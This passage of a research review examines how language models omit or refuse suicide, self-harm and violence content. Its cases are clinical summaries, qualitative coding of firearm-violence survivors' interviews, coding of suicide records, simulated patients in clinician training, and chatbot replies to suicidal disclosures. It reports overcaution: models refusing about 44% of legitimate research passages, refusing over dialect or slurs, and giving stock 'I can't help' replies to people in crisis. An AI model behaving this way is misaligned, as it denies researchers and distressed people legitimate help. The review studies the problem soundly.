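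In *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, Yang and Ha (2026) used automatic rules to check 139 AI summaries of Korean counselling sessions. One rule flagged any AI summary that did not reflect keywords about self-harm or suicide found in the session or a reference summary. It flagged eight summaries (5.8%). The corresponding rules flagged 15.1% for trauma and violence and 13.7% for addiction.

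Yang and Ha stress that these flags are prompts for human review, not confirmed errors. The percentages are hard to interpret because they use all 139 sessions as the denominator, including those in which suicide never came up. If suicide came up in 40 sessions, the summaries would have omitted it in 20% of them. A keyword rule also misses indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts.

The researchers propose keeping any summary flagged for self-harm out of the record until a clinician has compared it with the source and documented a decision. That is a reasonable safeguard, but 91.4% of the summaries triggered at least one of the study's rules, and reviewers who have to check nearly everything may soon stop checking carefully.

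A third method breaks both texts into small factual claims. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three small open models rephrase real hospital notes, then used Gemini 2.5 to check a sample of the results from two of them, Llama and Mistral. They calculated

precision = rephrased claims that the original supports / all rephrased claims

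recall = original claims that the rephrased note supports / all original claims.

Low precision means the model invented things, and low recall means it left things out. Llama's notes had a precision of 0.90 but a recall of only 0.59, and for notes of more than 2,000 words recall fell to 0.31. Someone who checked only whether each statement was true would have rated these longer notes highly, even though they omitted more than two thirds of the original claims.

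Recall counts every claim equally, so a note that omits only the patient's suicide attempt could still score 0.98. Developers who use this method for psychiatric records would need to calculate recall separately for claims about suicide and self-harm.

### Whether safety restrictions cause these omissions

Most of the evidence points to ordinary limits of summarising. The tool that Kahl and colleagues tested could handle only 8,192 tokens, and 27 comments were complaints about such technical limits. The tool also used the same prompt for emergency doctors and family doctors, who need different information. When one summary left out a premenstrual mood disorder for which the patient's medication had changed, a physician wondered whether the model was biased against considering women's symptoms. A single omission is not enough to show that either bias or a safety restriction was the cause.

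Liu and colleagues come closest to isolating a cause. When they had models rephrase notes in chunks of about 150 words instead of all at once, Llama's recall on long notes rose from 0.31 to 0.79. Safety training was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the improvement, and length evidently caused most of the loss. "Mental Process" was among the types of medical concept that the models omitted most often, but so were medical devices and cell components, which no content policy restricts.

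None of these studies tested whether models omit suicide more readily than other facts of equal clinical importance. Yang and Ha did not examine causes, and their three risk categories are all sensitive, leaving no neutral subject for comparison. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues did not test whether the model handled "No suicidality" worse than other psychiatric terms.

Researchers could test this directly, without much difficulty, by inserting one extra sentence at the same place in each of several hundred notes. In a randomly chosen half, the sentence would report suicidal thoughts, and in the other half something equally urgent but unrestricted, such as chest pain on exertion. A model would then summarise all the notes, and the researchers would count how often the summaries included each fact, using the service's logs to exclude anything the content filter blocked. If the model left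 out 10% of the other urgent facts but 20% of those about suicidal thoughts, about 200 notes in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A difference would still have two plausible explanations. Refusal training might have made the model avoid the subject, or the model might have learned to imitate human summaries, which often leave it out. Telling these explanations apart would again require a version of the model from before its refusal training.

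## Violence and suicide records coded by language models

Researchers also use language models to label text, and the models can omit sensitive subjects there too. In *qualitative coding*, a researcher attaches a short label, or code, to each passage of an interview or record, then groups similar codes into themes. *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis* gives the example of a passage about a patient who gets breathless on short walks and feels anxious about leaving the house. A researcher might code it as "activity limitation", "dyspnea" (breathlessness) and "anxiety", then group these with codes from other interviews into a theme about how symptoms affect daily life.

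Researchers code *deductively* when they apply codes chosen in advance, and *inductively* when they develop codes from the text. A language model can code deductively by answering a series of yes-or-no questions, but to code inductively it must identify what matters in a passage and describe it. In either case, if the model refuses to code a passage, the analysis omits what the person said there.

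### Interviews with survivors of firearm violence

In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two small language models to inductively code interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence in the Washington, DC area. An anthropologist on the team had interviewed each man for about an hour between 2013 and 2015, after he was admitted to a trauma centre. The original study focused on risky sexual activity, earlier trauma, community violence and feelings about retaliation.

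Three Black women coded the interviews by hand, which took about 35 hours in total. They identified 41 initial codes and merged them into 11 final ones, which served as the standard for the models.

The models were Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, with about one billion and eight billion parameters. Meta lets anyone download them, so the researchers could keep the confidential interviews on university servers. No provider's content filter was involved, so the refusals almost certainly came from the models' training.

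Zhu and colleagues cut the transcripts into passages of at most 256 tokens, roughly a paragraph, and asked a model to list the themes or codes in each. Some runs paired each interviewer line with its reply, and others grouped the replies by question. The smaller model also processed whole interviews. The researchers varied the role they gave the model, such as "an African American Studies anthropologist", and how they described the purpose, for a total of 118 runs. For four of these runs, a clustering program grouped similar codes, and the model named each group.

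On average, the models refused 44% of requests, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Pairing lines with replies produced about 249 passages per interview, or about 5,200 in all. A run on these passages would lose about 2,300 of them at the average refusal rate. For some of the men, the models left out up to 65% of what they had said.

### Subjects that triggered refusals

The models most often refused on the grounds that the men's descriptions of firearm violence were too graphic. Some refusals cited content that "promotes or glorifies violence", although the men were describing what they had survived. The models also often refused passages about sex or race, and explicit language or African American English made a refusal more likely. They almost always refused passages containing the n-word, even though the men were not using it as an insult.

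Sexual activity was one of the study's topics and one of the 11 final human codes, but it is not in any of the four published lists of final machine codes. Refusals may be only part of the reason, because clustering removed many other subjects. After clustering, the best run of each model matched only four of the 11 human codes.

The smaller model sometimes refused to name a group of codes, even though at this stage it was given only keywords and a few sample codes with their justifications, not the interviews. It refused to name two groups in its best run and three in its worst.

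The evidence on what triggered the refusals is fairly weak. Zhu and colleagues sorted the refusals by keywords in the models' replies, so the categories reflect the reasons stated there. For example, a reply containing "individual" or "medical" counted as a privacy refusal. If a passage contained a shooting, a slur and a mention of sex, the reply might mention only one of them. The researchers also report no comparison of the same passages in African American English and standard English, which could have tested the effect of dialect.

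Other research does suggest that words for social groups can cause refusals. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive language. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% and were highest on the collection of posts with the most words for social groups.

The 44% figure may also be too high, because small models sometimes give rambling answers that look like refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) rechecked 218,901 answers that an automatic judge had classed as refusals and found that 36.5% were probably not genuine. The correction mattered most for a model with 1.9 billion parameters, which often gave off-topic answers. Zhu and colleagues used an even smaller model and don't report checking a sample of the refusals by hand.

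### How a run can score well while losing much of the data

Zhu and colleagues judged each run by two scores. *Percent Captured* is the share of the 11 final human codes that at least one machine code matches, and *Percent Relevant* is the share of machine codes that match any human code. They counted two codes as a match if their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.6. Across all runs, the models captured 71% of the human codes on average, and 10% of the machine codes were relevant.

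A run's refusal rate had almost no relationship with either score (the correlations were weaker than 0.2). This is possible because people return to important subjects. If a theme appears in *k* passages and the model refuses each with probability *r*, the chance that it processes at least one of them is

1 − *r*^*k*.

The table gives this chance for the average refusal rate and for a subject that the model refuses nine times out of ten. It assumes that refusals are independent.

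| Passages that mention the theme | Model refuses 44% | Model refuses 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 98% | 41% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 88% |

Percent Captured requires only one match anywhere in the 21 interviews, so a run could leave out one man's whole account and still get the same score if others had raised the same subjects.

The score also can't show how many people a theme affects. Suppose ten men each talk about retaliation in two passages. The model refuses 20% of the passages from five of them and 80% from the other five, whose dialect it handles badly. On average, it will record the theme for 4.8 men in the first group and 1.8 in the second. The run will almost certainly capture retaliation, but a researcher who counts the men will find six or seven instead of ten, and most of the missing men will be from the second group.

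Loose matching can also hide an omission. The best run of the larger model captured 100% of the final human codes before clustering, but its closest match for "Sexual activity" was "Leisure activities". That run produced 6,968 different codes, so some will resemble a human code by chance.

The lack of correlation doesn't prove that refusals were harmless. The runs had very different designs, and those that used whole interviews captured 32 percentage points less than those that paired lines with replies. Differences this large could easily hide the effect of refusals. The refusal rate did not even correlate with the number of codes a run produced, even though a refused passage produces no codes. A fairer test would compare runs of the same design.

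Zhu and colleagues call the loss "narrative erasure" and conclude that researchers cannot currently use language models to code these narratives. The conclusion is reasonable for the two models they tested, but other researchers have coded records of violence and suicide with larger models and report no such problem.

### Suicide records coded at scale

The National Violent Death Reporting System is the largest source of violence and suicide records in the United States. The system covers suicides, homicides and several other kinds of violent death in all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, according to *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*. Trained staff read reports by coroners, medical examiners and police, and fill in more than 600 variables for each death.

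Ranjit, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants*, tested whether models could fill in 50 of these variables from the written narratives. Llama-3-70B agreed with the staff 85% of the time on average. Guessing would give 50% agreement, because each variable had a yes-or-no answer and the test set contained equal numbers of both.

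The model did particularly well on questions about guns, with about 98% agreement on whether someone had been playing with one. It did much worse at identifying a history of suicidal thoughts, where agreement was 63% and the model missed 73% of the cases staff had recorded.

Ranjit and colleagues report no refusal counts, and a refusal would look like an ordinary miss if their program recorded it as "no". But the model missed even more cases (77%) on a variable for whether the circumstances of the death were known, which is not an especially sensitive subject. The researchers also examined a sample of missed cases of depressed mood and mental health problems. In 88% of them, the evidence was in only one of the two narratives provided, so the model may simply have overlooked it. They did not examine missed cases of suicidal thoughts in this way.

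For six other variables, a suicide-prevention expert reviewed cases on which the model and the staff disagreed, and found that the staff's answer did not fit the narrative in 38% of them.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Stage Large Language Model Framework for Extracting Suicide-Related Social Determinants*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same records. The model first selected the sentences relevant to a factor such as eviction, then checked them, and finally classified whether the problem had occurred in the two weeks before the death. If the model left out a distressing sentence in the first step, the last step would probably return "False", as it would if the event had never happened, so the omission could go unnoticed. The researchers mention no refusals.

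*Exploratory Analysis of Nationwide Japanese Patient Safety Reports on Suicide* (Kurisu, Fujimori and colleagues, 2025) examines 213 hospital reports of suicides and suicide attempts by cancer patients. The researchers had GPT-4o answer questions such as whether a patient had shown depressive symptoms beforehand. The model could answer only "Yes" or "No", and had to answer "No" if the report did not settle the question. A "No" could therefore mean that the symptoms were absent or that nobody had recorded them. The paper doesn't mention refusals, which might also have been counted as "No".

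A psychiatrist checked 20 of the answers about depressive symptoms and agreed with 17. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 62% and 97%. Nobody checked the answers about suicidal thoughts in this way. GPT-4o found that 74 patients had expressed such thoughts before the incident, whereas a topic model assigned sentences from 173 reports to a topic the researchers named "Suicidal ideation". The topic model also covered events after the incident and groups sentences loosely, so the difference doesn't prove that GPT-4o missed about 100 patients, but it is large enough to justify rereading some of the reports.

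Two other studies provide some evidence against large losses from refusals. Balt, Salmi and colleagues (2025), in *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data*, used Llama 3 70B to code 38 interviews with people in the Netherlands who had lost a loved one to suicide. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, had GPT-4o mini search 171,468 messages and other entries that teenagers had typed on their phones. Neither study mentions refusals when reporting the model's performance. But if refusals were counted as "no", the share of relevant texts that a model refused to code can be no larger than the share it missed.

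| Study | Subject | Relevant texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranjit and colleagues | Playing with a gun | 3% |
| Ranjit and colleagues | History of suicidal thoughts | 73% |
| Balt and colleagues | Suicidal thoughts in the last months | 8% |
| Bloom and colleagues | Suicide-related language | 14% |

The recall figure for Balt and colleagues comes from their counts of 157 relevant passages found and 13 missed. They give the model's sensitivity (another word for recall) as 0.70, but that is its precision. Their counts add up to the full number of passages for each code, which suggests that they did not drop any refusals without reporting it.

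The teenagers' entries were full of slang, such as "kms" for "kill myself", but GPT-4o mini still found 86% of the entries about suicide. Its main weakness was false alarms, since only 36% of the entries it flagged were about suicide. Informal language about death therefore doesn't always lead to widespread refusals.

### Model size, wording and age

The models in the firearm study may have refused because they were small. Size affects how well models code. On a random sample of death records, Llama-3-70B's codes matched the staff's 82% of the time and Llama-3-8B's matched 54% of the time. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, a model with 70 billion parameters produced themes that resembled those of human coders, while one with seven billion gave superficial summaries and invented quotations.

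But a model can code records poorly without refusing, and *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* found that refusals were "largely independent of model size". Zhu and colleagues do not report separate refusal rates for their two models, which would have been a useful but limited test.

The form of the task seems at least as important. A model has to write about a shooting to list the themes of a passage about it, but it can answer a yes-or-no question in one word. Balt and colleagues also put two worked examples before each question, one answered "True" and the other "False", which makes another one-word answer very likely. This difference in task may explain much of the contrast with the firearm study, since both studies used Llama 3 models on distressing interviews. However, the studies also differed in model size and in who was speaking.

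Small changes in wording also matter. Zhu and colleagues found that when they asked for "codes", the models often discussed slang and coded language, so they preferred "themes". Yet the best run of each model used a prompt that asked for codes. One of their five prompts gave the model no role or research purpose. The paper reports how some of these changes affected quality scores but not how they affected refusals, so it is unclear whether this prompt was refused more often.

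Model age is the hardest explanation to assess. Meta released both of the firearm study's models in 2024, and none of the studies of suicide records or teenagers' messages discussed here used a model from 2026. Newer models may refuse far less. Anthropic's very low refusal rate for benign requests about suicide and self-harm is some evidence of this, but those requests were probably much milder than a transcript with gunshot wounds, sex and slurs. Newer models also don't necessarily find more. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1, a later model that reasons before it answers, had the highest precision on 14 of 16 factors but the highest recall on only three.

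Zhu and colleagues have published their code but withheld the interviews to protect the men, so only they could repeat the study with a current model. Even if the latest commercial models rarely refuse, researchers with confidential interviews may have to use models they can run themselves, and would need to know how often those models refuse.

### Reporting refusals by subject and by participant

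A study can report refusals only if its program records them separately from "no" and "cannot tell". *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), in which models drafted and edited social media posts, used a second model to identify refusals and reported the rates for each model and dataset before removing the refusals from the analysis. Removing the 1.03% of requests that Gemma 3 12B refused in one dataset can do little harm, but removing 44% could change the results substantially, for the same reason that blocked psychiatric notes do.

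The researchers should also check by hand whether they have identified refusals correctly. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), an automatic judge's labels matched human labels on 95 of 100 responses. Partial refusals are harder to identify. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97% of full refusals but only 49% of partial ones. In qualitative coding, a partial refusal might be a list of codes that includes "family" and "work" but omits the shooting described in the same passage.

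The model's stated reason for refusing a passage is a poor guide to what the passage was about. If people have already coded some of the interviews, researchers can instead calculate the share of passages under each code that the model refused. For the firearm study, this would show whether the model refused passages about sexual activity more often than those about health care.

They should also report the share of each person's account that the model refused, and compare groups. A small group can have a high refusal rate even when the overall rate is low. In Wang and colleagues' death records, 6.5% of the people were Black. If a model refused 20% of the records about Black people and 1% of the others, the overall rate would be only 2.2%. Wang and colleagues call for checks of how well models perform across groups, and these checks should include refusals.

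A difference between groups may arise because their passages contain different things. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) adjusts for this by calculating what each group's refusal rate would be if every group had the same mix of content:

adjusted rate for a group = Σ *r*(group, type) × *s*(type), summed over all types of passage.

Here *r* is the refusal rate for the group's passages of a given type, and *s* is that type's share of the collection. Suppose two groups contribute equal numbers of passages, and 60% of the first group's passages and 20% of the second's are graphic. A model refuses 70% of graphic passages and 10% of the rest, whoever is speaking. The unadjusted rates are 46% and 22%, but the adjusted rate is 34% for both groups because the model treats similar passages alike.

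The first group has still lost nearly half of its passages. A study should therefore report both the adjusted rate, which shows whether the model treats the groups differently, and the unadjusted rate, which shows whose accounts are missing.

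## Simulated patients that avoid talking about suicide

In clinical training, language models play patients so that students can practise interviewing, including asking whether a patient has thought about suicide. If the model avoids the subject, the student may wrongly conclude that the patient is not at risk. But many real patients avoid the subject too, so an evasive answer may be realistic.

### How a model plays a patient

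Developers usually make a chat model simulate a patient by giving it a written description of a person and telling it to stay in character. For *Patient-Ψ*, an early system, Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a patient's history, beliefs and emotions, a list of instructions and a conversational style. The style could be plain, upset, verbose, reserved, rambling or too eager to please, so a student could choose to interview someone who reveals little.

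Newer systems also make the patient's reluctance adjustable. *Training Psychiatry with AI* (Novak, Bodnár and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 psychiatric cases in three tiers: cooperative, resistant and non-cooperative. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, still in development, that goes further by withholding some facts from the model so that it can't reveal them early. The program gives the model each hidden fact only when that fact's opening condition and trust threshold have both been met. Trust rises when the student is considerate and falls when the student is dismissive.

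Trainees need this practice because assessing suicide risk means asking directly about suicide. The widely used Columbia scale includes questions about how often someone thinks of suicide, how intense the thoughts are and whether there is a plan. *Using GenAI to Train Mental Health Professionals in Suicide Risk Assessment* (Elyoseph, Levkovitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training is often theoretical, and that at best professionals usually watch a video of an assessment. Medical students also tend to fear that asking about suicide will make suicidal thoughts worse. Research cited in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that asking in clinical settings does not cause such thoughts and may reduce them.

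### Depression interviews with GPT-4

*Using AI to Train Future Clinicians in Depression Assessment* (Holderried, Sonanini et al., 2026) describes a study in which 148 medical students at the University of Tübingen interviewed patients played by GPT-4 in 2024. Clinical experts wrote three patients with different degrees of depression and suicidality. Each student chatted with one in German for 20 minutes, then judged how severe the depression was and which of four stages of suicidality the patient had reached: a passive wish to die, suicidal thoughts, plans or preparations, or suicidal acts.

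The researchers kept 135 of the chats, and the student chose the right stage in 67% of these. The researchers then examined 23 chats closely. The students' teachers had explicitly told them to cover suicide, but 14 of the 23 (61%) didn't cover it adequately. Five never raised it, and nine raised it but didn't explore it enough to judge the risk.

To find as many problems as possible, the researchers chose the 23 chats from those in which students had misjudged the patient, so the percentage does not describe the whole class. The share of the class who fell short could be anywhere from 10%, if the other 112 students all explored suicide properly, to 93%, if none of them did.

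The figure also describes the students' questions rather than the model's answers. If a student never asked about suicide, the simulated patient had no question to evade. The model never denied being suicidal, but Holderried and colleagues report that it sometimes responded "very avoidantly" to questions about suicide. These answers may have given students a false impression of the risk, and may have discouraged some of the nine students who asked too little from asking more.

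The researchers think this reluctance resembles that of some real patients, but they recommend clearer hints of risk in future versions so that the exercise isn't too hard for beginners.

### Whether the reluctance was acting

The simplest explanation for the evasive answers is that the researchers instructed the model to simulate reluctance in sensitive discussions, gave it example dialogues and had it reveal details only when a student asked.

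Safety training could have produced the same answers, since a model trained to be careful about self-harm might stay vague about it even in character. One contrast in the results seems to support this. When the model gave misleading answers about other symptoms, it made the patient seem more depressed than the script intended in 33 of 34 cases, but the researchers describe it as holding back only on suicide. However, the instruction to be reluctant would produce the same contrast, because suicide is probably the most sensitive subject in the interview.

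The study's check on the model's acting also can't show why the model was evasive about suicide. Experts judged whether each answer fitted the question and the script, and found that the model stayed in role in 93% of 778 exchanges. Since the script called for reluctance, an evasive answer about suicide could count as staying in role whatever its cause.

The researchers would have needed more than three patients, including some not instructed to be reluctant, to separate the two explanations. They set the model to vary its wording very little, so students who asked the same patient similar questions probably got similar answers. We can therefore learn little from the 135 chats about how GPT-4 plays suicidal patients in general.

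The cause of the avoidance affects what students learn. A reluctant patient should gradually open up to someone who asks patiently and well. If safety training is responsible, skilful questions may make no difference, and a direct question might even get a vaguer answer than an indirect one because it contains the word "suicide". Students could then learn to avoid the direct questions they came to practise. The researchers could check for this by comparing the answers to direct and indirect questions in their existing chats.

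Cross, Kayalackakom and colleagues (2025) blame a restriction more explicitly, though on weak evidence. In *Assessing ChatGPT's Capability as a New Age Standardized Patient*, they had ChatGPT play a patient with Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial muscles. A student later reported that ChatGPT could not give information about sexual history. The researchers attribute this to the constraints that keep ChatGPT from producing offensive material, and call the resulting loss of usefulness an "alignment tax".

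But a script about facial weakness may not have included a sexual history for the model to report. Only nine students took part, and the paper doesn't describe repeating the question with a history supplied.

### Simulators built to discuss suicide

Other models have played openly suicidal patients. In *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*, a pilot published in June 2026, Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play Sophie Moreau, a 30-year-old recently admitted to hospital after an aborted suicide attempt. Twenty nurses and nursing assistants from psychiatric units in Montpellier spent about 20 minutes writing a *safety plan* with Sophie in a typed chat. In such a plan, a clinician and patient list warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the patient's home safer. After the chat, the model took the role of a psychologist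 and gave the participants feedback.

The participants gave the simulator an average of 15.1 out of 20 for realism and 31.9 out of 40 for acceptability. Their willingness to manage an actively suicidal patient rose from 6.65 to 7.75 out of 10. Most had training in safety planning and all worked in units that treat suicidal patients, so they would probably have noticed if Claude had refused to discuss suicide.

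The pilot did not test disclosure, though, because participants already knew from the task that Sophie was suicidal. Nobile and colleagues also did not evaluate whether the dialogue was accurate or how good the finished plans were. If Sophie had been vague about dangers at home, the plan would have lacked an important step, and the ratings might not have shown it.

Students' favourable ratings of a practice tool are weak evidence that it improves their skills. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) tested several ways for 25 psychotherapy students to review their practice with simulated patients. The students rated a combination of AI feedback and detailed reflection highest, but they used fewer strong questions in the session after it, according to an automatic measure.

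Elyoseph and colleagues also relied on self-ratings. In their study, which had no control group, 43 professionals assessed the suicide risk of a patient played by GPT-4o, and the professionals' confidence rose from 6.0 to 6.4 out of 10. The p-value was 0.027 in a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. A two-sided test would have given roughly 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

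Bossio Botero, Yadav and colleagues came much closer to testing disclosure in a pilot published in October 2026, *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*. They built simulated patients that speak, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the MADRS, a depression scale that scores ten symptoms, including suicidal thoughts, from 0 to 6. A program drew a random score for each symptom and rejected implausible combinations, such as strong suicidal thoughts with little depressed mood. The model then received the scores with descriptions of the matching behaviour.

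Five experienced raters each interviewed the same four patients, two cooperative and two guarded, using a standard interview guide. They agreed well on suicidal thoughts, with an intraclass correlation of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement). Because there were only four patients, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.99.

Agreement among raters means that the patients gave a consistent impression, but not necessarily the intended one. Suppose the researchers had set the severity of the four patients' suicidal thoughts at 0, 2, 4 and 6, and every rater had scored them 0, 1, 2 and 3. The raters would agree perfectly, although the patients had revealed only half of that severity.

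Comparing the raters' scores with the intended ones avoids this problem. Across all symptoms, the raters scored the patients 0.52 points too high on average, so Claude did not generally tone down their depression. But the gap varied between symptoms, and Bossio Botero and colleagues don't discuss suicidal thoughts separately, so Claude could still have understated those while exaggerating other symptoms.

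### Patients who cooperate too much

Developers more often complain that simulated patients reveal too much. Mohta and colleagues list oversharing among the most common problems, and *PatientAct* (2026) adds a lack of resistance and a tendency to disclose everything at the same pace. The Bell's palsy study found both extremes in ChatGPT, as students also reported that it offered more information than a regular patient would.

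In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly simulated patients improve. They ran seven models in two simulators and compared the results with conversations in which people talked about depression. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the people's messages were repetitive accounts of their problems, with little reflection. The simulated patients began to move on from such accounts around the third turn and soon became more positive. The human conversations came from actors and paid volunteers, so they may not match real therapy either.

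*Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025) links this agreeableness to training on human ratings, which can teach a model to go along with whatever the user wants. Unlike a safety restriction, this tendency is not specific to any subject, so it should make a patient as forthcoming about suicide as about insomnia or drinking.

Hoang and colleagues say that safety training limits how well models imitate depressed speech, but they cite earlier research for this and don't test it. They found that the choice of simulator can affect realism more than model size does, so developers can probably correct some of the problem through better design.

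Excessive cooperativeness is likely to make a simulated patient reveal suicidal thoughts at the first question, while safety restrictions are likely to keep the patient vague. In a model with both tendencies, the two might partly cancel out and produce believable hesitation by accident. Both could also make a patient hopeful too soon, so a quick recovery isn't good evidence of either.

Developers now deliberately make simulated patients resistant. Human judges rated the quality of resistance on a five-point scale and scored the clients in *PatientAct* 0.67 points higher than those of the best earlier system. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) also measures whether its simulator resists at the right moments. These systems should give trainees better practice, but they make a safety restriction harder to notice, because an evasive answer about suicide now looks like part of the patient's designed resistance.

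The system that Mohta and colleagues are developing could avoid this difficulty because its program decides when to tell the model that the patient is suicidal and whether each reply should be evasive. An evasive answer is part of the design if the program has withheld the fact or chosen an evasive style. If it has done neither, the design doesn't explain the evasion. A developer who logs both decisions could count the unexplained cases.

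### A fair test of disclosure

A fair test would start with simulated patients who have preset levels of suicidal ideation. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, already includes a suitable set of 100 characters. Thirty are at high risk, thirty at medium risk, thirty at low risk and ten at no risk. Belli and colleagues assigned other traits at random, including how readily each character discloses things, so the most suicidal characters are not systematically the most guarded.

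The ten characters without suicidal thoughts are essential. A model that claimed to be suicidal in every interview would otherwise get a perfect score.

Clinicians should also confirm that each script describes the intended severity. In the Tübingen study, three additional experts reviewed the patient written as moderately depressed, and their ratings implied severe depression. If experts disagree about a script, the model may not be the cause of a mismatch between the intended severity and the patient's answers.

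Trained interviewers would then ask every patient the same direct question about suicidal thoughts and the same follow-up questions. The follow-ups need to be fixed because some interviewers persist longer than others. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) describes a patient who answered a question about self-harm with "not really" and mentioned getting tired of everything. The language model conducting the interview moved on to asking about the patient's concentration. A clinician who got a comparable answer kept asking about related subjects, such as hopelessness, for six turns.

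People who don't know the intended level would sort the answers into five groups: full disclosure, understatement, evasion, denial and refusal to continue in character. The researchers would record any content-filter errors separately.

The test needs two comparisons to distinguish acting from a restriction. The researchers would tell half the patients to answer honestly when asked and the other half to be reluctant. They would also create matching patients with a different shameful secret that companies have little reason to restrict, such as debts hidden from the family. The table gives two invented sets of results.

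| Secret | Told to answer honestly | Told to be reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden debts | 95% disclose | 60% disclose |
| Suicidal thoughts, if a restriction is at work | 75% disclose | 40% disclose |
| Suicidal thoughts, if the model is only acting | 95% disclose | 40% disclose |

Patients told to be reluctant disclose suicidal thoughts 40% of the time in both cases, so their answers alone aren't enough to identify the cause. The Tübingen study had only reluctant patients. The difference appears among patients told to answer honestly, because acting doesn't explain why they would reveal debts but hide suicidal thoughts. Even then, the model might be imitating how people write about suicide rather than following its safety training.

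Such a test would be feasible. If 95% of the honest patients disclosed debts and 85% disclosed suicidal thoughts, about 140 interviews on each subject would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The interviews could be short, but the researchers should spread them over many characters.

Whether the reluctant patients are realistic is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing them with people. Belli and colleagues point out that nobody has settled on a standard for realism, and that therapy transcripts are a poor guide to how people talk to chatbots. For clinical training, a reasonable comparison would be to give actors the same scripts and have the same interviewers question them.

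## Chatbot replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts

When a person tells a chatbot that they want to die, a clinician would want the reply to acknowledge the distress, ask whether the person is safe and offer a way to reach human help. But such a disclosure uses many of the same words as a request for help in dying, and a model that mistakes it for such a request may decline to talk about it.

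### Sympathetic replies with little in them

For *The Goldilocks Zone* (2025), Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues entered each of ten suicide-related queries three times into each of five AI tools between February and May 2024. Some queries were popular search terms, and others were searches by people who were later hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Two clinical psychologists on the team coded the content of the 150 replies.

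The researchers counted 79% of the replies as supportive. Only 24% gave a crisis line's number, 11% asked a follow-up question, and 4% (six replies) contained anything from evidence-based suicide prevention, such as advice on making a safety plan. The tool displayed 19% of the replies with a notice that the content might violate its policies.

| Tool (30 replies each) | Empathic tone | Crisis line number | Evidence-based content | Violation notice |
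|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 29 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-4, institutional version | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bing Copilot | 26 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini | 6 | 29 | 3 | 0 |

The 79% figure overstates how supportive the replies were, because a reply needed only an empathic tone to count as "supportive". ChatGPT's usual reply qualified, although it told the user "I can't provide the help that you need" and suggested talking to someone else. Gemini usually gave a phone number but showed little sympathy. At most 13 of the 150 replies (six from Gemini and seven from Copilot) could have included both a phone number and an empathic tone.

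Violation notices did not reliably show how restricted a tool was. The institutional version of GPT-4, which ran through Microsoft's Azure service, never displayed one, yet it answered almost every query with the same refusal. It also misread one query about a suicide method as a complaint about physical pain and advised medical attention. Noels and colleagues would have classed the repeated replies as canned refusals and attributed them to a filter. Van Meter and colleagues tested the tools only from outside, so they could infer that developers had been very cautious but not how the restrictions worked.

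The study is weaker evidence about disclosures because six of its ten queries concerned methods of suicide, which a chatbot should withhold. Only one, "everything seems overwhelming and pointless", resembles something a person might say to a friend. But a tool can refuse to describe a method and still give a crisis number, so the choice of queries doesn't explain why three of the five tools never gave one. Copilot's results illustrate the danger of looser restrictions. Its replies varied the most, and it gave all eight harmful replies, mostly through the links it attached.

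Later models still gave the stock refusal. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) sent 2,044 messages from public mental health datasets to five models and had GPT-4o mini score the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). GPT-4o mini was also one of the five, and it often told people in crisis that it couldn't provide the help they needed, which typically scored 3. Its replies to messages about suicidal ideation received a 3 in 27% of cases, far more often than any other model's. GPT-5-nano, a later OpenAI model, more often gave regional helplines and simple techniques for calming down.

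### Eight models under four sets of instructions

Goel and colleagues tested disclosures more directly. They used 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, 1,500 from a social media dataset called SH-Detection, and 243 from X that annotators had labelled as being about self-harm. Eight models replied to each post under four conditions:

- In the baseline condition, the prompt contained the post and asked for a kind, clear and helpful reply.
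- In the label condition, the prompt also described what the post was about. For the Reddit posts, a classifier supplied themes such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. For the other two datasets, the label was self-harm.
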